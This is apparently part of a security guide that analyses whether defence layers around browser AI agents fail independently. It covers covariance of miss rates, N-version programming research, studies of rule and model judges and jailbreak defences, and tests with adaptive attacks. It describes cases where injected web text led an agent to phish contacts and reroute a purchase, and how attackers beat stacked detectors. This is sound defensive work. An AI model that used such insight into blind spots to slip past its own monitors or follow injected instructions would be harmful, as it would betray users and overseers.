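| Priority | Server crawler without accounts | Assistant with webmail and payments |
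|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patched browser, sandbox on, new virtual machine for each job | Rules and confirmation for sending, posting and paying |
| 2 | Block on internal and metadata addresses | Limits on which sites and accounts each task can use |
| 3 | No secrets on the machine, no memory between jobs | Labels on strangers' text, including in memory |
| 4 | Comparison of collected facts with other sources | Separate profile without other extensions |
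| 5 | Input filter that skips flagged pages | Resistant model, with a filter that makes later checks stricter |

The crawler's worst case is an exploit or a request to an internal system, because it opens a huge number of unvetted pages and has no inbox to steal. It can't use a short allowlist because its job is to visit sites that nobody has listed, so keeping secrets off the machine matters more. Three rows of the main table barely apply, since the crawler has no private data to post or to leak through a frame and no need for extensions.

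False facts are a bigger risk for the crawler than they may seem, because nobody watches it work and one shop's false price may go straight into a database that other software acts on. Comparing several sources catches a false fact planted in one of them, but not one planted by an attacker who controls most of them.

For the assistant, the damage comes from actions that its owner wants it to be able to take. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* demonstrates this with two attacks that needed no software vulnerability and that a better virtual machine would not have prevented. In both, a victim asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from a thread on X. In the first, Atlas then sends phishing messages to all the victim's WhatsApp contacts. In the second, it fills an Amazon basket, changes the delivery address to the attacker's and has Amazon's shopping assistant complete the order.

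The Amazon attack also shows why a confirmation prompt on the final "buy" click isn't enough. Atlas never had to make that click, because a second company's assistant finished the purchase. The change of delivery address was the better place to stop the attack. Signing up for a newsletter never requires that change, and the attacker could not have received the goods without it.

The assistant still needs a patched, sandboxed browser, but the browser vendor usually supplies the patches and the sandbox, so they take less of the builder's time. Model resistance comes last in its column because it can't guarantee anything about payments.

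The order of priorities can change when someone adds a feature. If the crawler's operator gives it a mailbox so that it can confirm registrations, an attacker gains something to read and a way to send messages. The first priority in the assistant's column then applies to the crawler too, but nobody is there to confirm anything, so the operator would have to rely on a fixed rule, such as letting the mailbox receive messages but never send them.

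## What it means for layers to fail independently

The theft of the order history succeeds only if several layers fail on the same attack. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the chance of that only if they fail independently. Under that assumption, an input filter and an output check that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4%, and a third layer of the same quality would bring the figure down to 0.8%. A builder who assumed independence could claim almost any level of safety by adding enough mediocre layers.

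The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. To test this, a builder needs the conditional miss rate, which is how often the second layer misses an attack that the first has already missed. For any layers A and B,

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses})$$

where the bar means "given that". The layers are independent if the conditional miss rate equals B's ordinary miss rate, here 20%. If B misses half of the attacks that got past A, the joint miss rate is 10%. If it misses all of them, B adds nothing.

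Engineers also use "independent" more loosely, for layers that different teams built. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) traces the confusion to early work on fault-tolerant software, in which researchers hoped that independent teams would build independent programs that failed independently. Only independent failure has a formal statistical definition, and independent teams and programs don't guarantee it.

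### Averages plus covariance

Layers usually fail together because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that layer A misses a particular attack $x$, and let $P(x)$ be the share of all attacks that take that form. A's average miss rate is then

$$Q_A=\sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)$$

and B's average, $Q_B$, has the same form. Suppose that for any one attack, A's success or failure has no bearing on B's. The chance that both miss attack $x$ is then $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$. This assumption is weaker than it looks, because anything that could trip both layers at once, such as a page so long that both time out, can count as part of the description of $x$.

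The covariance of the two miss rates measures whether they rise and fall together from one attack to the next:

$$\mathrm{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\sum_x P(x)\,(\theta_A(x)-Q_A)(\theta_B(x)-Q_B)$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves $\sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)-Q_AQ_B$. The sum in that expression is the joint miss rate, so

$$P(\text{both miss})=Q_AQ_B+\mathrm{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

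Simple multiplication gives $Q_AQ_B$, and the covariance is the error in that answer. Throughout the table, each layer misses 20% of attacks on average, and the two types of attack are equally common.

| Pattern | Filter misses (type 1, type 2) | Check misses (type 1, type 2) | Both miss | Check's miss rate after the filter has missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 1%, 39% | 1%, 39% | 7.6% | 38% |
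| No variation | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 1%, 39% | 39%, 1% | 0.39% | 2% |

When both layers have the same weakness, the joint miss rate is $\tfrac12(0.01^2+0.39^2)=0.0761$. If the layers failed independently, the rate would be 4%; the covariance adds the other 3.61 percentage points. Of the attacks that the filter misses, 97.5% are of type 2, which the check also misses more often. A third layer with the same weakness would lower the joint rate only to 3.0%, compared with 0.8% if all three layers failed independently.

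When the layers have opposite weaknesses, their joint failure rate is $0.01\times0.39=0.0039$ for either type. This is about a tenth of the rate under independence, so a builder can do better than independence.

A layer with a higher average miss rate can therefore be the better one to add. Suppose the builder replaces the second layer in the first row with one that misses 58% of type 1 and 2% of type 2. The new layer's average miss rate is 30%, but the joint miss rate falls from 7.6% to 0.68%. A builder who buys the two products with the lowest average miss rates could easily choose the wrong pair.

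Littlewood and Strigini, who apply the formula to pairs of intrusion detectors, recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack. These rates also give an upper limit on the combined miss rate without assuming independence, because two layers can't both miss more attacks of one type than the better layer misses alone. The limit is 1% for layers with opposite weaknesses and 20% for layers with the same weakness, and a limit of 20% doesn't guarantee any improvement over a single layer.

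### Programs that failed together

The formula comes from research on safety-critical software. Engineers hoped to make such software more reliable with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the output.

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that even perfect separation between the teams would not make their programs fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the argument. Some inputs are harder than others for any programmer, so the model gives each input a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Both programs face the same difficulties, so the covariance becomes a variance:

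$$P(\text{both fail})=Q^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In one of the review's examples, 99% of inputs never make any program fail, and the average program fails on 0.58% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times the rate you get by multiplying their individual failure rates.

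*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method then has its own difficult inputs, and the covariance can be negative if one method is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and colleagues caution that builders cannot simply assume a negative covariance in a real project and have to measure the dependence.

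*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the full journal paper on the best-known experiment, whose tests took place in 1984. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a version of the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

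Individually, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently (calculated from the published test statistic). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Pairs of programs varied widely in how often they failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of them too, although the Irvine program failed fewer than one in 1,000 tests overall. Another pair failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected by chance.

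Some of the students had made the same mistake without copying from each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. People who build filters for injected text could also share a misconception, such as that an attack always contains a command.

Knight and Leveson warned that a single small program might not be representative. Supporters of N-version programming attacked their study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of inaccuracy. Littlewood and colleagues report that later experiments also found dependent failures. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence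 where the required failure rate is extremely low.

Extra versions can improve reliability even when their failures are dependent. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs from the experiment, deciding by majority vote, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular group.

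The question has come up again because language models make it easy to produce code. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If the same model writes them all, its tendencies may lead to shared mistakes, as the students' misconceptions did.

### Layers that need each other

In all these cases, the layers work as designed, but the same attacks happen to get past them. Structural dependence is a different problem, in which one layer works only while another is intact, so an attacker who breaks the second also disables the first.

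Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a group of servers that back each other up. If an attacker who gets into one can use it to corrupt the rest, each extra server gives attackers another way in. They also quote the simpler case of encrypting data with two methods that use the same key.

Browser agents have many such dependencies. The proxy that Anthropic put inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine relies on nobody gaining root there. A confirmation prompt relies on the software that draws it, and label tracking relies on the renderer reporting the page accurately.

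Suppose that an attack has a probability $c$ of breaking something that both layers need, and that they otherwise have a joint miss rate of $P_0$. The overall rate is

$$P(\text{both miss})=c+(1-c)P_0$$

With $c$ at 1% and the opposite weaknesses from the table, this comes to about 1.4%. The shared part accounts for nearly three-quarters of that, and no improvement to either layer can bring the total below 1%.

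Tests that use only injected text won't reveal structural dependence between layers. Injected text doesn't take over the harness, so the layers could look independent in thousands of such tests and still fail together when someone exploits a bug in the harness. Builders have to look for this dependence in the design by asking what an attacker who controlled each component could do to the others.

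Some builders link layers deliberately, for instance by making output checks stricter when the filter flags a page. This can be a good design, but it makes the checks least strict on attacks that the filter missed. The joint miss rate therefore depends on the checks' miss rate on attacks in unflagged pages rather than their average miss rate.

### Common causes in a browser pipeline

A common cause is a single fault or attack property that makes several layers fail together. The following five are likely in a browser agent.

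| Common cause | What fails together | How to separate the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same model family | Agent, classifier and critic all misjudge the same wording | Add a rule that doesn't use a model |
| Same page view | Two filters that read only HTML both miss an instruction in an image | Scan every view the agent uses, and check its actions |
| Same process | One exploited bug switches off the filter, the labels and the output checks | Enforce network rules outside the virtual machine |
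| Same allowlist | Browser and proxy both allow an upload to an approved site | Add a rule on what the request does |
| Same tired user | One person approves a whole series of prompts without reading them | Set limits that nobody can waive during the task |

The user is the easiest shared cause of failure to overlook, because each prompt looks like a separate check. If the user approves 93% of prompts and decides on each one independently, the headphone attack gets through all five prompts under SPIDES about 70% of the time. If the user instead approves everything on 93% of occasions and reads carefully on the rest, all five prompts fail together and the attack gets through 93% of the time. Adding a sixth prompt would then interrupt the user again without making the attack less likely to succeed.

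Moving a layer to its own process removes one shared cause of failure, but separation can at best make the layers independent. To do better than that, a builder has to choose each layer for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity. An action check that backs up a text filter is an example.

### Four pairs of layers

If two layers are copies of one classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text, the second misses every attack that the first misses. The conditional miss rate is 100%, and the joint miss rate stays at 20%. The formula gives the same result. $\theta(x)$ is 1 for a fifth of attacks and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.16, which added to the 0.04 makes 0.20.

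The second copy is more useful if it receives a different version of the page. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs that had made some of the 27 programs fail, then ran the programs again. Depending on the fault, the programs failed again 0 to 99% of the time. A classifier that reads both the HTML and a screenshot might benefit in a similar way, but it would still miss any attack whose meaning it can't recognise in either.

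Classifiers from two vendors have different weights and probably different training data, so they won't miss exactly the same attacks. But both judge the same text, and an injection disguised as a puzzle is hard to catch for any classifier that looks for commands. Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests that the two will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that using judges from different vendors helped little, although those judges assessed agents' actions instead of web pages. A second vendor may still be worth paying for, but multiplying the two miss rates would probably overstate the benefit.

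A classifier and a network rule are much more likely to fail independently, because the classifier reads the wording and the rule checks the destination. Rewording the attack doesn't change where the data goes. For data theft, the rule stops every attack that needs a forbidden address and none that can use an allowed one. If 20% of attacks use an allowed address and the classifier misses 20% of those, the two layers together miss 4% of attacks, which is the product of the two rates.

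Failures of the classifier and the address rule can still be correlated through the attacker's skill. Someone who knows to send data through an approved site probably also writes less obvious injections. If the classifier misses 35% of the attacks that use allowed addresses, 7% of all attacks get past both layers, even if the classifier still misses only 20% overall. The rule also has to run where a compromised browser can't change it, or the two layers are structurally dependent.

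Chrome's critic never receives page text, but the planner does read the page and influences the metadata that the critic checks, so an attacker can still reach the critic indirectly. This matters little when an action is plainly out of place, such as opening a mailbox during a headphone comparison, and in those cases the critic is a good backup.

An output check is a weaker backup for an input filter when the harmful action resembles the user's task. For example, the user may want a comparison emailed to their sister, and an injection changes only the address. The resemblance can fool the models used in both layers, which raises both miss rates, so their covariance is positive.

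Other features of the design also link the planner and the critic. When the critic rejects an action, it sends the planner feedback, which gives a hijacked planner another chance. If the critic misses 5% of harmful proposals and judges each one independently, three tries raise the chance of getting one through to about 14%. Parker also says that a variant of the critic decides whether the planner may open a new origin. An action that misleads the critic may therefore mislead the variant too, so builders shouldn't count them as two independent checks. The critic makes attacks harder, but builders can't simply multiply its average miss rate by the planner's to estimate how often attacks will succeed.

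### Attackers who choose their attacks

Every rate in the formula is an average over some mix of attacks, and the attacker controls the mix. When both layers have the same weakness, an attacker who sends only type 2 attacks doubles the joint miss rate from 7.6% to 15.2%. An attacker who keeps searching may find an attack that gets past both layers nearly every time, and the 7.6% then doesn't measure the danger to the next victim.

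Independence on a fixed set of attacks doesn't solve this. Yang warns that his own measurements offer no protection against an attack aimed at cases that every layer misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) argue in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that layers' failures on the same input can't predict an adversary's success against the assembled system.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that a deliberate attack is still uncertain for the defender, who doesn't know what the attacker will try or when it will work. Rates also help to estimate how many attempts an attack will take. Against two layers with the same weakness, an attacker making independent type 2 attempts needs about seven on average to succeed. If the layers have opposite weaknesses, the average is 256 with either type. The benefit is modest, but it fits Parker's stated aim of making attacks "difficult and costly".

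Fixed limits cap the harm, and the cap and the miss rate together determine whether an attack is profitable. Suppose a rule limits the attacker's gain to $50 per success and each attempt costs $1. At a joint miss rate of 7.6%, an attempt brings in $3.80 on average, so the attack is profitable. At 0.39%, it brings in about 20 cents, which is less than it costs. Without the cap, a single success could cover the cost of thousands of failed attempts.

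The number of attempts an attacker needs also depends on what they learn from each failure. If two independent layers each miss 20% of attacks, an attacker who has to beat both at once needs 25 attempts on average. If error messages show which layer stopped an attempt, and the attacker can adjust the attack to beat one layer without making it fail at the other, five attempts per layer may be enough. The attempts then add up to ten instead of multiplying to 25, so the harness should reveal as little as possible about why it refused.

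Average rates are most useful when attackers post an injection without testing it first, or get banned when they fail. They also help a builder compare two designs on the same attacks. They are much less useful when attackers can rehearse on their own copy of a consumer browser, because they only have to search for a working attack once. One review containing an injection may also reach thousands of agents, so each attempt takes almost no effort. Littlewood and Strigini likewise distinguish the time before the first successful intrusion from the period after it, when attackers may exploit the known hole intensively until someone fixes it.

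A builder facing an attacker with that kind of access should assume that every probabilistic layer will eventually fail and ask what the fixed rules still permit. A correct rule that keeps the agent out of the mailbox still holds, as long as the attacker can't switch it off. If the attack targets only the recommendation, the builder has only the probabilistic layers to rely on, and their average miss rates are least informative about a patient attacker.

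## Testing whether the layers fail together

Two studies from 2026 measured how often layers around a language model miss the same attacks. One tested gates that check an agent's actions, and the other tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Neither study involved a browser, but BrowseSafe++ reports some results for layers tested together on web pages.

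### The correlation measure

Both studies use a correlation coefficient, φ. If layers A and B miss shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of attacks, and both miss a share $p_{AB}$, then

$$\varphi=\frac{p_{AB}-p_Ap_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

The numerator is the covariance. The denominator rescales it so that φ is 0 for independent layers and 1 for layers that miss exactly the same attacks. If two layers each miss 20% of attacks and 7.6% of attacks get past both, φ is about 0.23.

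φ can't reach 1 when the layers have different miss rates. Suppose that A misses 5% of attacks, B misses 50%, and B misses everything that A misses. B then adds nothing to A, yet φ is again only about 0.23. A builder should therefore also report the conditional miss rate, the share of A's misses that B also misses, which is 38% in the first case and 100% in the second.

### Rules and judges for agent actions

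Yang tested whether a rule-based gate and model-based gates miss the same harmful actions. The rule-based gate searches the text of a proposed action for 174 patterns. The four model-based gates are GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Yang gave every gate the same 1,119 actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud settings, and each gate returned allow, warn, block or review, which passes the decision to a person. The actions went directly to the gates, as if an attacker already controlled the agent.

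Of the 560 actions that a gate should have blocked, Opus missed 59. The rules missed 7 of those 59, or 12%, close to their 13% miss rate on all 560. Haiku missed 29 of the 59, or 49%, although it missed 10.5% overall. The rules therefore caught about the same share of these actions behind Opus as they did alone, while Haiku caught a much smaller share than it did alone.

Yang also converts each pair's joint miss rate into the number of independent layers the pair is worth:

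$$n=\frac{\ln p_{AB}}{\ln\sqrt{p_Ap_B}}$$

For Haiku and Opus this is $\ln 0.052/\ln 0.105$, or about 1.3. The figures above count a review as a catch. If a review counts as a miss, any two of the four judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. The median φ is 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for the rules with a judge. In a later test, GPT-5.5 and a judge from DeepSeek were equivalent to only 1.26 layers, despite coming from different vendors.

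A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but any three judges together already caught every action that the new rules caught.

How "review" answers are counted matters most for unattended pipelines. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if somebody handles those reviews and 9.8% if nobody does and the actions run. A builder should count a "review" answer as a miss if the finished system would run the action without anyone checking it.

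These results don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang's formal test of independence failed, mostly because there were too few joint misses. The rules also come from Yang's own project, which tuned them on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after tests on another. On the third set, which the rules had not been written for, they missed 53% of harmful actions. On 558 risky shell scripts from another team, every layer missed most cases, and the misses of paired rules and judges were about midway between complete overlap and independence.

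The closest equivalent in a browser is a fixed rule on destinations combined with a model that reviews actions. The general pattern should carry over, but the numbers probably won't, because a browser's rules check origins and addresses instead of patterns in commands, and a click reveals much less about its effect than a shell command does.

### Seven layers against jailbreaks

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers of defence around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model, and repeated the experiment on Llama 2. Two layers block text with unusual wording or characters. A third is a guard model, which classifies prompts and answers. Two more are probes, small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations. The last two are a system prompt that encourages refusal and a voting scheme that runs the model on several slightly garbled copies of the prompt.

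The attacks used a search program that put stock sentences in front of each of 100 harmful requests and recombined those sentences to make the model more likely to comply. The program adapted to one layer at a time, and the researchers ran the search three times from different random starts.

With no defence layer, 74% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded. The guard model cut this to 3%, while each of the other six layers left it between 65% and 75%. Across the 15 pairs of those six layers, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like a serious shared weakness.

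But some requests are easier to get past any defence. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model with no layers in independent runs of the search and compared which requests succeeded. The runs succeeded on largely the same requests, with an average φ of 0.62 across three estimates that ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair of layers exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is within the range of the estimates. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a weakness shared by any two layers adds to the overlap that repeating the attack produces by itself.

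They also fitted a model in which difficulty is the only thing the layers share:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{attack succeeds})=\alpha_d+u_i$$

Here $\alpha_d$ measures how easily attacks get past layer $d$, and $u_i$ measures how easy request $i$ is to elicit. The logit converts a probability into a number that can take any value. The model assumes that the layers fail independently for any given request. It predicts an average φ of 0.49 for the 15 pairs, and the observed average is 0.59, so differences in request difficulty account for about 83% of the correlation.

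The share varies with the model and with how difficulty is measured. A simpler method, which adjusts for how often each request succeeded with no layer, gives 71% on Vicuna and 34% on Llama 2. For his pairs of judges, Yang gets 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers he uses to measure difficulty.

The remedy depends on why the layers fail together, even though the cause makes no difference to the user. If some attacks are hard for every model to recognise, a different classifier will help less than a rule that doesn't depend on the text.

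### Scoring each layer on the others' attacks

The φ values for the 15 pairs compare which requests succeeded against each layer, but the search produced a different prompt for each layer. In a deployed stack, the same input has to get past every layer. Suppose a prompt phrased as a puzzle always gets past the input filter but never the agent, while a direct order does the reverse. Each layer then fails every time against its own attack, but neither attack gets past both. To detect this, a builder has to test each layer on the attacks found against every other layer.

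Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with 800 prompts on Vicuna. Each layer had 100 prompts from a search against it, and another 100 came from a search with no layer in place. The last column gives the correlation between attack success with the layer and attack success with no layer.

| Layer | Prompts blocked | Attacks that succeeded | φ with no layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely-text filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
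| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Odd-token filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Voting on garbled copies | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The unlikely-text filter and the early-layer probe have a φ of 1.000 with each other because neither layer blocked anything and both passed on the model's own answers. Without the comparison to an undefended model, a tester would have mistaken this result for a perfect shared blind spot.

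Block rates can also overstate how much protection a layer adds. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its outcomes still correlated with those of using no layer at φ = 0.965, because most of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. A browser's input filter could similarly achieve a high block rate by flagging injections that the agent would ignore.

### Attacking the assembled stack

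Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the layers together. Without the guard model, the other six layers let 57% of attacks on Vicuna succeed, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Multiplying the six separate success rates predicts about 14%. When the layers were tested separately, 47% of requests had got past every one of them, which was a closer estimate but still too low. On Llama 2, the same method predicted 1.3%, but 6.3% of attacks succeeded.

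Together, the seven layers also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, although only 60 were refused by any layer when each was tested separately. Two of the layers change what the model generates, so a combination can trigger refusals that no layer causes alone. A browser's sanitiser could have a similar effect if its changes to a page confuse the classifier or the agent.

The share of attacks that got past the guard model rose from 3% to 19% when the attacker was a language model that rewrote its requests after reading the target's replies. This attacker was more successful even though it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts.

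These percentages don't transfer to a browser agent, because the targets were old, small models, the attacker wrote the user's prompt instead of planting text in a page, and none of the layers resembled a network rule. The methods still apply, particularly to a browser's classifier and the agent's own resistance, which both depend on how a model interprets text.

### Joint results from web pages

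In pooled data from Chen and colleagues, 15 models were slightly worse at flagging the injections they followed than at flagging injections in general. In a separate test, the models flagged 74.15% of the 11,035 injections they had followed, compared with an average of about 78% of all attacked pages (calculated from the published Markdown scores). This may suggest that a model used as its own input filter would catch most of the injections it would otherwise follow, but at a slightly lower rate than it catches injections overall.

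Even that comparison is unreliable because it combines very different models. Claude Sonnet 5 followed injections that it had also flagged about 12 times as often as GPT-6 Astra did, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to flag attacks. Models that follow many injections contribute most of the 11,035 cases, so the 74% may not apply to any model a builder would choose.

Pooling results across models can also create a correlation between layers that no single model has. Suppose one model's filter and agent each fail on 10% of attacks, another's each fail on 50%, and the failures are independent within each model. Both layers then fail together on 1% of attacks for the first model and 25% for the second, an average of 13%. But in the pooled results the filter and agent each fail 30% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives only 9%. The four-point difference comes entirely from mixing a strong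 model with a weak one, so builders should test the exact models they plan to combine.

Running a single detector on several views of the page helps somewhat. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.70% of attacks in its best view and 87.68% when a flag on the HTML, the Markdown or the accessibility tree counted as a catch. If its misses in the three views had been independent, the combination would have caught about 97%. The combination also flags at least 35% of clean pages, because the detector flags that many from the accessibility tree alone.

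The adaptive attacks on seven unprotected agents also overlap heavily. The attacker beat all seven on 27.73% of tasks, compared with about 12% expected if the agents had failed independently. Part of the difference arises because every agent was easier to beat when the attacker only wanted to change an answer. Calculating separately for answer-only and state-changing goals raises the expected figure, but only to about 18%. However, the attacker tuned the injections to each agent, so the 27.73% doesn't mean that one injection beat all seven.

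### An adaptive attacker against a guarded agent

The most direct evidence on browser layers comes from Chen and colleagues, who put their BrowseSafe-Guard detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector scanned each page as Markdown before the agent read it and replaced flagged pages with a notice. The researchers then repeated their adaptive attack on the same 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task.

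| Share of tasks on which the attack succeeded | Agent alone | Agent behind detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Within 64 attempts, state-changing goals only | 82.13% | 66.67% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of pages with the original injections. If the detector and the agent had failed independently, the attack's success rate would have dropped from 4.00% to about 0.2%, or two tasks, but it succeeded on 14. Injections good enough to control the agent may also be harder to detect. The evidence is weak because there are so few cases, and in some of them the block itself may have achieved the attacker's goal of disrupting the task.

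Against revised injections, the detector mainly delayed the attacker, raising the average number of attempts per task from 10 to 17, with every unsuccessful search counted as 64. The success rate rose from 70% after 16 attempts to 84% after 64 and was still rising when the test ended. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 got past the detector, and the other 14 achieved their goal even though the detector had blocked the page.

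On most tasks, an attacker who could revise the injection got past both the agent and a detector that catches 95% of known injections. Flash-Lite was one of the weaker agents in the unprotected tests, so a more resistant one would probably do better. But multiplying the two static miss rates would have underestimated the joint failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

### Listing shared parts and switching layers off

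Before running any attacks, a builder can list the model, process, page view, allowlist and account that each layer depends on. Anything that two layers share, as Chrome's planner and critic share Gemini, could cause both to fail together.

The list should include the exact model version, which the harness should record on every call. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, only one field in the call record showed the change. If a builder's agent ran on the older version and the critic was meant to run on the newer one, such a switch would leave both layers running on the same model.

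Next, the builder runs the same attacks on the full stack and again with each layer switched off in turn. The difference shows what each layer adds to the others. If removing a layer changes nothing, that layer may be useless, or it may be a backup for another layer that caught the same attacks in this test. The builder can tell which by switching off both layers.

Harmless tasks need the same runs, because layers can block more together than they do separately.

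### Assuming that one layer has failed

Testing a backup layer requires attacks that have already passed the layer in front of it. If an input filter misses 500 of 10,000 injected pages, only those 500 measure how well the agent resists what the filter lets through. The builder should also collect attacks developed separately against the filter, the agent and the critic, and score all three layers on every set. The results should then be compared with those of an agent that has no other protection.

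Output checks need to be tested with attacks in which the agent obeys completely, like the scripted ones used to test *ceLLMate* and SPIDES. Otherwise a weak check could go unnoticed because the model resisted the attack. In the headphone example, the script would open the order history, start an email to the stranger and press send. The tester would record which layer stopped each step, then switch that layer off and run the script again.

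Some dependencies between layers appear only when the attacker controls software instead of text on a page. A tester can get root access inside the browser's virtual machine and try to reach a blocked address, or run code in a renderer and send the harness false page content. If the network rule still holds and the output checks still run, those layers don't rely on the compromised part.

### Injecting timeouts, crashes and refusals

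A layer fails closed if the action is stopped when the layer breaks down, and fails open if the action goes ahead. Layers rarely break down in ordinary tests, so the tester has to cause breakdowns deliberately.

| Fault to inject | Response that fails closed |
|---|---|
| Input classifier times out | Harness holds the agent's next action and answer |
| Page exceeds the classifier's length limit | Harness withholds the unscanned part |
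| Critic crashes or returns an unreadable verdict | Harness treats it as a veto |
| Network proxy stops | Browser loses its connection and can't bypass the proxy |
| Confirmation prompt can't appear | Harness treats it as a refusal |
| Page arrives without its trust labels | Harness treats all its text as untrusted |

The last row is stricter than SPIDES, which trusts unlabelled text on sites that the user trusts.

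Detectors sometimes fail to return a verdict. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of attacked HTML pages and 18% of clean ones. A harness that treated a refusal as "no attack found" would have let all those attacked pages through. Counting refusals as attacks is safer, but Chen and colleagues found that this raised the false-positive rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%. Another detector, Jev 1.13, could not process about 12% of HTML pages, mostly because they were too long.

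An attacker can cause some of these faults on purpose, for instance by padding a review until the page exceeds the limit. If the harness fails closed, the padding may stop the user's task, but this is usually better than letting the agent act on unscanned text.

### Attacking everything, and doing it again

After testing the parts, the builder should run an adaptive attack on the complete stack. The attacker should get at least as much feedback as a real one could get from their own copy of the product. The builder needs to use at least two different attack methods, because the guard model did much worse against its second attacker. The tests also need their own isolation, because badly configured test environments have already let AI agents into real organisations' systems.

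The tester has to check directly whether the attacker achieved their goal. In 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks on the guarded Gemini agent, the agent also finished the user's task. A test that checked only whether the agent completed the headphone comparison would have recorded most such attacks as harmless.

Results go out of date with every model or browser update. In Yang's main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly blocked 4 of 379 harmless ones. The older Sonnet 4.6, in a separate test on the same actions, missed 21 and wrongly blocked 76. A stack tuned for one version would need new thresholds for the other. The general pattern was more stable, since rules and judges still overlapped much less than pairs of judges did.

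The attacks also need updating. Chen and colleagues sorted the injections they had found on live websites by type, placement on the page and goal. They had found 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. Because every injection has a date, a builder can train a filter on older attacks and test it on newer ones.

### How many trials are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that zero successes can't reasonably rule out. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, that limit is roughly

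$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

In one of Yang's three sets of actions, none of the 129 harmful ones got past both the rules and a judge. The true joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

The table gives the number of attacks needed for typical questions. The last two rows assume that the builder knows each layer's miss rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting the dependence at the usual 5% significance level.

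| What the builder wants to establish | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| Joint miss rate is below 1% | 300, with no joint miss |
| Joint miss rate is below 0.25% | 1,200, with no joint miss |
| Joint miss rate is below 0.1% | 3,000, with no joint miss |
| Two layers that each miss 20% together miss 7.6%, not 4% | About 280 |
| Two layers that each miss 5% together miss 0.5%, not 0.25% | About 4,000 |

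Better layers need larger tests because joint misses are rarer. A system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the true joint miss rate is exactly 0.25%, all 1,200 attacks in a test will fail only 5% of the time, compared with 74% of the time if the true rate is 0.025%.

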